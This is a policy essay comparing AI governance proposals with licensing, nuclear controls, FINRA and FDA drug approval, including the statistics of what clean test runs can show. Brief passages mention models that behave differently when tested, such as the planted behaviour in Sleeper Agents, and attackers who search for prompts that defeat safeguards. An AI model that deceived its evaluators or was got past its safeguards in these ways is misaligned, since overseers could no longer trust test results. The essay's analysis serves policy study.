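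Autonomy may even make one precedent fit better, since professional licensing exists for people who act on their own judgment. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, concludes that licensing suits AI advice in principle, because its purpose of ensuring competence applies equally to a system that gives medical or legal advice without supervision. The article concludes that professional discipline in its present form is less suitable, because it relies on the threat of sanctions, and the author doubts that a machine-learning system would change its behaviour in response.

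Nuclear power is a similar case on a larger scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out limits to the analogy between nuclear technology and AI, and mentions that North Korea got round the controls. It still treats the nuclear regime as a "proof of concept" that institutions can govern a sought-after and dangerous technology across the world. That conclusion needs only a few similarities between the two technologies because it claims only that such a regime is possible. It doesn't settle whether inspectors could count AI models as they count fuel rods.

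The new designs count against the sweeping version of the objection, that older institutions offer no lessons for AI. Hadfield and Clark would have governments license private regulators, audit them and withdraw their licences for bad work, and Ball proposes much the same. Licensing the examiner instead of the AI company is a real change, but these designs still rely on licensing and supervision. Hadfield, Clark and Ball also learn from past failures. The rating agencies and the 737 MAX could not serve as warnings if AI were too different for any precedent to apply.

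### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. Some early users saw cyberspace as a separate realm where ordinary law did not belong. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject made as much sense as "the law of the horse". Courts had decided many cases about horse sales, kicks and races, he said, but anyone who wanted to understand them should study the general law of contracts and injuries. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in 1999 that lawyers could learn something general from cyberspace, because software can control what people do as effectively as a statute can.

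Each was partly right. Laws against fraud still applied online, and ordinary contract law covered most online sales. But in 1996 the US Congress wrote a special rule that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* says that AI faces the same choice, and notes that people now argue about how far to regulate the internet, no longer whether to.

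The episode is a reason to be suspicious of claims that a technology is beyond the reach of existing law. It doesn't prove the claim wrong for AI, since the internet of 1996 did not make decisions or deceive its testers. Lessig's argument also supports Ball's. If software can regulate behaviour, AI may well offer better ways of overseeing AI, and a government that copied an old agency exactly could miss them. That is a reason to leave room for experiment, but it does not show that the old agency would fail.

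### Normal technology, but no licences

How new AI is and whether a precedent applies to it are separate questions, and people combine the answers in different ways. Hinton is alarmed by AI but still takes drug approval as his model. Ball also expects AI to transform society, but he opposes a central regulator. The McGill article suggests that AI advice may be just another case of people relying on experts who know more than they do, so it starts from the existing rules for professionals.

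In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They still reject licences for AI developers, mainly because licences would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. Those objections don't depend on AI being novel, so they would be just as strong if AI turned out to be as unusual as Ball believes.

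## The view that parts can be borrowed where their conditions hold

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for rejecting licences apply only to licences. Someone could accept all of them and still want developers to report accidents as airlines do, or want government inspectors to work in developers' offices. Many researchers likewise judge the precedents part by part, rather than copying an institution whole or dismissing it because AI is new. They ask what each part needs in order to work and whether those conditions hold for AI, as Carpenter and Ezell do for drug approval.

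Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by monitoring uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other, few facilities can produce them in a usable form, and they give off radiation that inspectors can detect. Some researchers want governments to monitor advanced computer chips in a similar way. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips and few companies make them, so the first two conditions hold fairly well, but chips aren't radioactive. Also, once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it without owning the chips that trained it, a problem with no nuclear counterpart. A government could sensibly borrow export licences and records of who buys chips, but it shouldn't expect detectors to find smuggled chips or chip controls to contain a model that is already public.

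### Forty-three comparisons with nuclear technology

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make comparisons of this kind. Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that mentioned AI alongside terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without really studying a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or proposed only to extend existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

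Critics of the analogy usually point out that AI is software, that private companies build it and that it has many peaceful uses. Hatz accepts these differences but found that researchers use the comparison for three purposes that don't require the two technologies to be much alike.

Stafford and colleagues, for example, borrowed concepts from two kinds of race. They combined the logic of a nuclear arms race, in which each side's search for security threatens the other, with that of a patent race, in which the first to finish gains the most. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

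Researchers also look to precedents for warnings. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the offer as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz also counts the finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI as a useful warning.

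The third purpose is to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. In the 1940s senior officials seriously proposed that countries hand over their most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive that idea for AI, and that history makes it harder to dismiss as naive.

A precedent used as a warning must resemble AI more closely than this list suggests. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if today's governments would react to a rival's lead roughly as Stalin's did. Chips and uranium need not have much in common, because the cases only have to be similar in the respect the lesson depends on, which here is the rivalry between governments.

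Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case, so most of the researchers in her sample had already decided that nuclear history was worth their time. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but it can't show how often the comparison misleads people or whether the policies it inspires work better than others. She also passes on the cautions that the nuclear age happened only once and that nobody can rerun it without a particular treaty to see what difference the treaty made.

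### A FINRA for AI

A July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shows how difficult piecemeal borrowing can be. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain was "probably only a few short years away". He called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States.

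FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes and enforces rules, monitors each day's trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses people who sell securities, and resolves disputes. Federal law gives it these powers. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. Members must hand over records when FINRA's investigators ask, and FINRA can fine or expel members. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

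Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share each frontier model with the new body up to thirty days before release. The body would test the model for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, review would be required to deploy a model in the United States.

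Hassabis's proposal takes only its funding and supervision arrangements from FINRA. FINRA mainly polices how brokers behave and doesn't test financial products for safety before they go on sale. The thirty-day review is closer to drug approval, so FINRA's record is poor evidence on whether the review would work.

Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, and described the signals from the Trump administration as "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet models with the industry's input (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The body would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped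 draft the plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Technology leaders had been complaining that recent federal measures to slow the release of frontier models were arbitrary, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model from its first day.

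### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They and Duffy, who works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that a body like FINRA could be reasonable but that its designers had left five questions open. Some of these questions come from AI itself, but a different precedent might avoid the ones that come from using FINRA as the model.

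If developers fund the body that judges them, it may go easy on them, as credit rating agencies did with the issuers that paid them before 2008. FINRA tries to protect its independence with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues note a worry that the public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police its market properly. Two years earlier, two economists had pointed out that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' margins wide. The problem could be worse in AI, because FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, whereas a handful of developers might provide most of an AI body's budget, and each could threaten to stop paying.

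Evaluating AI models raises a national security problem. FINRA doesn't produce state secrets when it examines a broker, but an evaluator who learns how a model could help someone make a biological weapon may well do so. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for spies. If intelligence agencies took over the body to protect it, it could lose its public role, but if they stayed away, dangerous abilities might go unexamined.

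Legitimacy is a problem for a private AI regulator. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would accept an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of international standards. They also doubt that the public would trust tests that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The first problem arises because people use the same models all over the world, and the second because they use them for almost everything. The authority of private regulators is also in doubt under American law. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because FINRA, as a private body, was probably not entitled to put a firm out of business on its own. A private AI body that tried to block a release could face a similar challenge.

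Outside evaluators' access is now limited to what a developer chooses to show them, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Nothing about AI makes this necessary. FINRA doesn't have the problem because its members must open their records, a legal duty whose omission from the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan creates the problem there. Nguyen and colleagues also worry about talent, since many of the people who could test a frontier model well work for the developers. This problem is partly familiar, as financial regulators also lose staff to better-paid jobs in the industry.

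Measurement is probably the hardest of the five conditions to meet, and the difficulty comes from AI itself. A FINRA examiner can check whether a broker kept customers' money separate from the firm's own. AI lacks equivalent methods, as Hadfield and Clark also complain. Models reach the top scores on existing tests, published results often omit their margin of error, and a certificate may describe a system that has since changed.

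Nguyen and colleagues propose remedies that would replace much of FINRA's design. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies. Developers would instead pay for shared testing tools, and outside organisations such as the research institute RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, would run the evaluations. Multi-year agreements would tie funding to access, including access to models a company uses only internally, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. Until measurement improves, the body would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result.

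This would be more independent than FINRA, which writes rules, examines firms and punishes them itself. But the design includes nothing like FINRA's power to fine or expel firms. During the voluntary phase, a developer that did badly in an evaluation could still go ahead with its release and accept the damage to its reputation.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that support for Hassabis's idea was growing within a week of his essay. In early August the White House finalised something narrower, a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). More than a month later it still hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 15 September, two months after the essay, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create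 a standards body on FINRA's model (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Hassabis now had the support of his two main competitors, including the one whose chief executive preferred a federal agency, though the body did not yet exist.

### Federal examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy document that names no author, also combines precedents, drawing on nuclear safety, biosafety, bank supervision and weapons procurement. It leaves no role for industry self-regulation.

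Under this plan, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers during model development, with full access to models and facilities. They would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also need independent testing before deployment. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

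This design avoids some of the problems in Hassabis's plan. Developers would have no seats on the body that directed the examiners, and they couldn't choose what the examiners saw. Federal staff with security clearances could also handle secret findings more easily than a private organisation. But the hazard scale depends on measurement, which is just as difficult for a government as for an industry body.

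The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could reach. An AI model has no comparable quantity for an inspector to measure. Biosafety levels, which the framework also cites, fit AI better because they rest on experts' judgement of how dangerous a germ is, how it spreads and what the laboratory does with it. But those experts can draw on decades of infections and laboratory accidents, while AI experts would have six months, in a field where Nguyen and colleagues find no settled science of assessment.

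Resident examiners depend less on a precise scale, since they can watch a company's decisions as it makes them. But inspectors who spend years at one site may come to see things as their hosts do, so the American nuclear regulator limits its resident inspectors to seven years at a site. Examiners also have to be willing and able to act. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses there, but the Fed's own review concluded that they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

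The framework gives its examiners no explicit power to stop a release, and its penalties apply mainly to companies that supply the military and intelligence agencies. A developer that sold only to the public could apparently release a model despite the examiners' objections.

### Leaving out the part that made it work

The main objection to borrowing parts of an institution is that it's easy to copy its visible features and leave out whatever made them effective. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, raises a version of this objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026). He accepts that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow part in governing AI but argues from financial history that they can't replace public oversight.

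A week earlier the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had made a similar demand in a letter to the Senate's leaders with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits (ARI, 2026). They wrote that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

The objection applies well to Hassabis's plan. Brokers obey FINRA because they can't do business if it expels them, and FINRA has to do its job because the SEC supervises it. The plan's voluntary phase would keep the industry's money and expertise but postpone that compulsion. Developers who found the voluntary phase comfortable would also have a reason to argue that the process wasn't yet proven.

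Defenders of piecemeal borrowing can reply that this is a reason to check the parts more carefully. A designer who checks what industry funding needs to work will find compulsory membership and a public supervisor, and can borrow all three together. A designer may also have good reason to leave a part out. Gadinis, for example, omits a government regulator because the White House would control it.

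FINRA's history gives this reply some support. When Congress authorised self-regulatory associations for brokers in 1938, firms could choose whether to join, and membership did not become compulsory for nearly all of them until 1983. The NASD still attracted much of the industry, because its members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other, which made staying out expensive. A voluntary body for AI would need similar pressure, such as a rule that federal agencies may buy only models the body has reviewed. Otherwise a developer that expected a bad review could stay out.

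## Drug approval: can an AI model be defined and tested before release?

An AI developer that expects a bad review can stay out of a voluntary standards body, whereas a drug company cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The FDA's power to refuse approval attracts people to drug approval as a precedent. But the agency can use that power sensibly only because it knows what product it is judging and can learn a good deal about that product from trials. It is much less clear that a regulator could know as much about an AI model.

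### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A new drug goes through these steps:

1. The company tests the molecule in the laboratory and usually on animals, to see what it does to the body and at what dose it becomes poisonous.
2. The company asks the FDA for permission to test it on people, and may begin after thirty days unless the FDA objects.
3. In Phase I, between 20 and 100 people, most of them healthy, take the drug while doctors watch for toxic effects.
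4. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works and at what dose.
5. Phase III usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients. Chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or an older treatment, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug.
6. The company sends the FDA a dossier of its results with a proposed label, and FDA staff go through the data themselves before they decide.
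7. After approval, companies and doctors report suspected harms, and the FDA can order more trials, often called Phase IV.

### The laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962

Congress took more than half a century to build this system. Carpenter and Ezell recount that the law of 1906 let federal officials inspect drugs and take bad ones off the market, but gave them no veto over new ones. Officials also had to win in court. From 1912 they could act against a false claim that a medicine cured cancer, but only if they proved that the seller meant to defraud, which protected sellers who believed in their own remedies.

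In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the product for safety, and the government could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. In 1938 Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could normally start selling the drug if the FDA didn't object within sixty days.

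Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, faced that deadline in 1960 when she reviewed thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the United States had only 17 known cases. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

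The FDA then had outside experts review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, though companies had sold them for years.

### Why the tests need the veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as the power to demand tests combined with the power to refuse a product. They argue that each power makes the other more effective. An agency needs good data to make its decision, so it has a reason to specify how firms run their trials and to check that they comply. Firms have a reason to follow these rules because the agency may refuse approval if a trial is badly run. The agency also usually wants more evidence than a firm would want for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would.

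The FDA's power to demand tests and its power to refuse a drug would each be much weaker alone. If it could demand tests but not refuse a drug, a company could report alarming results and still sell the drug. President Biden's 2023 executive order left AI developers in roughly that position. If an agency could refuse products but not demand tests, it would have to trust the company or guess.

The agency's veto gives it influence over companies that want its goodwill for their next application, and this should carry over well to AI. AI developers probably depend on their next product even more than drug companies do, because competitors can overtake a model within months.

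### Does AI meet the conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that drug approval assumes: a definite product, firms that the agency can find, measurable risks, visible testing and development, and an industry whose structure makes all this manageable. Since they wrote in 2024, AI has moved closer to meeting some of these conditions than others.

The FDA regulates molecules more than companies. A molecule has a fixed structure, so the agency can combine results from a thousand patients knowing they all took the same drug. An AI model is harder to define. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and a regulator would have had to decide whether that was a new product or a new version of an approved one. A model's behavior can also change through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, or through added software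 that lets it browse the web or run programs. Two companies can therefore use the same model with very different risks, even without changes made after approval.

Governments have used computing power as a rough dividing line. Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. Regulators can check such a figure fairly easily, but it is only a loose guide to danger, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing. Congress had to invent the legal category of a "new drug" too, however, and a law on AI could define the product as a model together with its tools and safeguards, and list the changes that require a new application. Some borderline cases would be decided arbitrarily, as they are under many workable laws.

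Approval just before release may come too late for AI. A drug that fails its trials and is never sold endangers almost nobody, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that thieves could steal an unreleased AI model. A regulator might therefore want to approve large training runs or the operation of data centres, as well as releases. An unreleased model can also do damage inside the company that made it, which is presumably why OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra before its own staff could use it. The FDA also reviews drugs before the first human trial, and that review may be a better precedent for AI than the one before sale.

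Frontier developers are easier to identify than their products. Training costs have kept their number small, as Carpenter and Ezell thought likely, although they warned that cheaper methods could let in many smaller organisations less able to test and report. Deployers are a harder case, because a hospital that builds a diagnostic assistant on a developer's model creates much of the risk by deciding what the assistant is for, but may know little about how the developer trained the model.

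The most serious mismatch is perhaps in measuring risk. Drug regulators know where to expect most problems. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have spent decades working out how to detect the damage, how often it occurs and what it leads to. AI testers know some of the harms to look for, such as help with weapons, but they can't list them all or put reliable probabilities on the ones they know. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which left out a severe enough fall in house prices, because both test only for disasters that people have thought of. They also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

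AI tests also tend to measure a stand-in for the harm itself. Nobody can test whether a model will lead to a biological attack, so testers check whether it answers questions that an attacker might ask. Drug regulators use stand-ins too, and Carpenter and Ezell note that most or all new drugs in some fields are now approved on measures such as tumour growth. Stand-ins can be badly misleading. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths. In a large American trial in the late 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. Researchers could find that mistake by counting deaths, but AI testers have no similar count of biological attacks to show whether their tests predict harm.

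Testing is also easier to observe in medicine than in AI. A company can't begin a drug trial without telling the FDA, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about it too. An AI developer could run an evaluation ten times and report only the best result. Carpenter and Ezell found developers' documentation patchy and thought some internal tests might leave no detailed record. They contrast this with banking, where regulators see hundreds of figures about each bank every quarter and government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. Since then, some American states have made AI a little easier to observe by passing laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

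Drug development is also harder to hide than AI development, because insurers won't pay for an unknown drug and doctors are unlikely to prescribe it. AI has no equivalent check, although whoever owns the data centre can see large training runs. Secret or foreign AI development would limit what any national regulator could do. Doctors and insurers also do some of the regulator's work by refusing to prescribe or pay for drugs they think are useless or dangerous, while hardly anyone does the same for chatbot users.

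Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier AI may not exist yet. They caution against reading their comparison as an "impossibility result", because policy or changes in the industry could create the missing conditions. The history of drug regulation supports the latter point. In 1906 the US government had no power to veto drugs and scientists had no modern clinical trials, and the two developed together over the following decades.

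### What 3,000 clean tests would show

Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. They call the general version the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3/*n* when *n* patients, for any large *n*, have no bad event.

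This is useful, but if a million people went on to take the drug, a rate just under the limit would still mean almost 1,000 cases of liver failure.

Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times and nothing goes wrong. If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day. More testing could help. No company can recruit 30 million patients for a drug trial, but a developer could run 30 million automated tests. If none failed, the limit would fall to 1 in 10 million, or about one failure a day.

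The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble a random sample of later use. Suppose 2% of real use consists of long tasks of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails in a tenth of these and nowhere else. The model will pass every test, whether there are 3,000 or 30 million. But its true failure rate will be 1 in 500, twice the supposed limit, and it will fail 20,000 times a day.

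The tests must also be independent of one another. An examiner learns little more from three thousand rewordings of the same question than from a few dozen. The examiner has to be able to recognise a failure, which is hard if it is a subtle flaw in a long computer program. And the model has to behave in the test as it does elsewhere. The planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* showed that an examiner can't assume it will.

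Unlike drugs, AI models also have opponents. No one searches for the rare patient whose liver will fail on a drug and then makes other patients' livers fail in the same way, but people do search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. If one prompt in a million works, an attacker who tries a million at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then reuse and share it, so the average failure rate before the search is a poor measure of the danger afterwards.

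Passing every test also does not limit how much damage one failure could do. A bad reaction to a drug usually harms the person who took it, whereas a model that helped someone attack a power grid could harm millions of people at once. A failure rate of 1 in 10 million might be excellent when each failure harms one person, but intolerable when a single failure could harm millions.

Medicine has some of these problems too. Trials often leave out pregnant women and very frail patients, and doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions it was never tested on. One study found that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs in the United States in 2001 were of this kind. But a doctor who prescribes a heart drug for migraine still knows roughly what it does to the human body. The uses of a general-purpose model have much less in common than the uses of a drug.

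Three thousand test runs without a failure would be good evidence for a narrower claim, about how reliably a model does one task. If a bank wanted a model to answer customers' questions about mortgages, it could draw 3,000 questions at random from last year's enquiries and have mortgage advisers check the model's answers. If they found no serious mistakes, the bank could be fairly confident that the model would make them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary enquiries, at least until the model or the customers' questions changed.

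### Approving applications or approving models

The bank example suggests that regulators should approve particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. AI Now, an American research institute critical of the technology industry, calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It thinks FDA-style rules fit best where a company applies AI to a definite purpose. For the underlying models, it doubts anyone could identify all the possible harms in advance, and it suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole system. It would still require developers to document their models and training data, because anyone evaluating an application needs that information.

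*Safe before Sale*, a 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, draws a different lesson. It recommends that approval cover the general-purpose models themselves, with checks throughout a model's life and developers responsible for proving safety. Regulators would examine the most important evidence directly, helped by outside evaluators with proper access to the models. The main reason given is that a flaw in a widely used model spreads to all the products built on it, and the companies that build those products often can't find or fix it.

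Both institutes have a point, because they are concerned with different harms. A regulator can sensibly test a hiring tool for bias where employers use it, while testing the underlying model for every possible job would be hopeless. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't apply for approval of that use, so only the developer, or an agency with power over the developer, can deal with that danger before release. Approving applications would therefore miss the catastrophic risks that worry Hinton most, and approving models would miss many everyday risks.

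AI Now Institute also wants AI developers to show that their products work, as drug companies have had to since 1962. AI policy has been mostly about harm. The institute argues that nobody can weigh risks against benefits without evidence of the benefits, and that some AI products would fail such a test. Requiring this evidence seems right for a tool marketed as predicting which prisoners will reoffend. It is less useful for a general-purpose model, because there is no single claim to test and users can often see for themselves whether the model has fixed their program or translated their letter.

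Approval regulation would also produce knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now Institute project, has argued that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, the poor state of AI testing is partly a reason for approval regulation as well as an objection to it, because developers would spend more on the science of testing if they couldn't sell anything without it. However, an agency that started before the science existed would have to decide its first cases on weak evidence.

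### The FDA's own record

People killed by a bad drug can be identified, but those who die because a regulator delayed a good drug never learn that it could have saved them. Critics say the FDA worries too much about approving bad drugs because officials get into trouble for that mistake but not for delays. In 1985 the policy analyst Dale Gieringer estimated, in a journal published by the Cato Institute, that FDA delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while the agency's extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties.

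Later research also found large gains from speed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They calculated that drugs the FDA approved under the faster system and later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

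Gieringer compared the FDA with foreign regulators, who also required tests, and Philipson and colleagues compared a slower FDA with a faster one. Their estimates are good evidence that an approval agency can be too slow. But since neither compares the FDA with having no drug approval, they provide hardly any evidence that a country would do better without an approval agency.

Thalidomide is the best-known case of lives saved by caution. West Germany, with less than a third of America's population, had several thousand affected children. But approval can also miss dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

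The right amount of caution depends on the disease. The FDA's usual statistical standard accepts about a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the best figure for pancreatic cancer would be more than 20%, because the disease kills most patients quickly and they have so little to lose. For prostate cancer it would be nearer 1%. An AI regulator would face the same choice with much worse data. It might reasonably accept weak evidence of safety for a model that helps to find new antibiotics inside a secure laboratory, and demand much stronger evidence before letting the public download the same model.

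The FDA's record is weaker after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another 8 studies for review. AI Now Institute also finds that the agency's power falls sharply once a drug is on sale. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of approving a model in exchange for promises of later research. It could issue approvals that expire unless the developer delivers the results, which would preserve some of its original power to refuse approval.

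### Delay, cost and large companies

Drug approval takes time and money, and large companies can bear both more easily than small ones. The libertarian writers Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for "technological stagnation". AI Now opposes their position but accepts part of this criticism. It says regulatory hurdles in the drug industry hold back competition, and asks whether the AI licensing that Microsoft lobbied for would favour established companies. It also worries about the FDA's reliance on industry fees, because the agency has to discuss its budget with the companies that pay them. The Ada Lovelace Institute favoured compulsory fees, which at least prevent a company from refusing to pay an examiner it dislikes.

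AI approval need not take as long as drug approval. Clinical trials are slow largely because doctors have to find patients and wait to see what happens to them, whereas a developer can run many tests of a model in hours. Some effects would still take months to appear, such as what a companion chatbot does to lonely teenagers, but a review of whether a model helps with hacking could be over in weeks. Even a delay of several weeks could hurt a developer, because a competitor may release a better model in the meantime. It would also hurt some users, such as a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic tool.

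The effect on competition would depend on which models needed approval. Companies that can afford to train a frontier model can afford thorough tests, so a rule limited to such models would probably keep out few competitors. The objection would be much stronger if every start-up that adapted a model needed approval. Open-weight developers would have a particular problem, because they might have to show that a model stays safe after strangers have removed its safeguards.

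Hinton doesn't want AI development to stop. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he made his proposal shortly after attending a closed briefing for US senators, where the idea of making AI companies prove their products are safe before selling them had come up. The meeting left him slightly more hopeful about politicians, although he pointed out that the senators who came were the ones already concerned about AI.

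Hinton's urgency fits awkwardly with his chosen precedent. If he is right that the situation may be much worse within a year or two, no government has time to repeat the FDA's development from 1906 to 1962. Carpenter and Ezell would prefer to learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports, but they admit this could fail if the worst harm comes early and is hard to undo. A government that shared Hinton's fears could start with a law like that of 1938, requiring developers to submit their evidence and giving the agency a fixed time to object. The agency would need competent staff and a list of tests, but not a finished science of AI safety.

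### Who has to prove what

Even a weak approval system changes what happens when nobody knows whether a product is safe. The three drug laws differ in this respect, and so do the American arrangements for AI under discussion in 2026:

| Arrangement | Who has to make the case | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Drug law of 1906 | The government, in court, after the drug is on sale | The drug stays on sale |
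| Drug law of 1938 | The company submits evidence of safety, and the FDA has to object in time | Without evidence, no sale; without an objection, the drug goes on sale |
| Drug law of 1962 | The company, on safety and effectiveness | The drug stays off the market |
| Voluntary US testing of AI models, 2026 | Nobody | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The government, in court | The developer can release the model |

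Because the White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, a developer doesn't have to prove anything before releasing a model. The government may still learn something useful from the tests, and a developer may hold back a model after seeing the results. But while the framework was unpublished, outsiders couldn't tell what a developer had to show or what would happen after a bad result.

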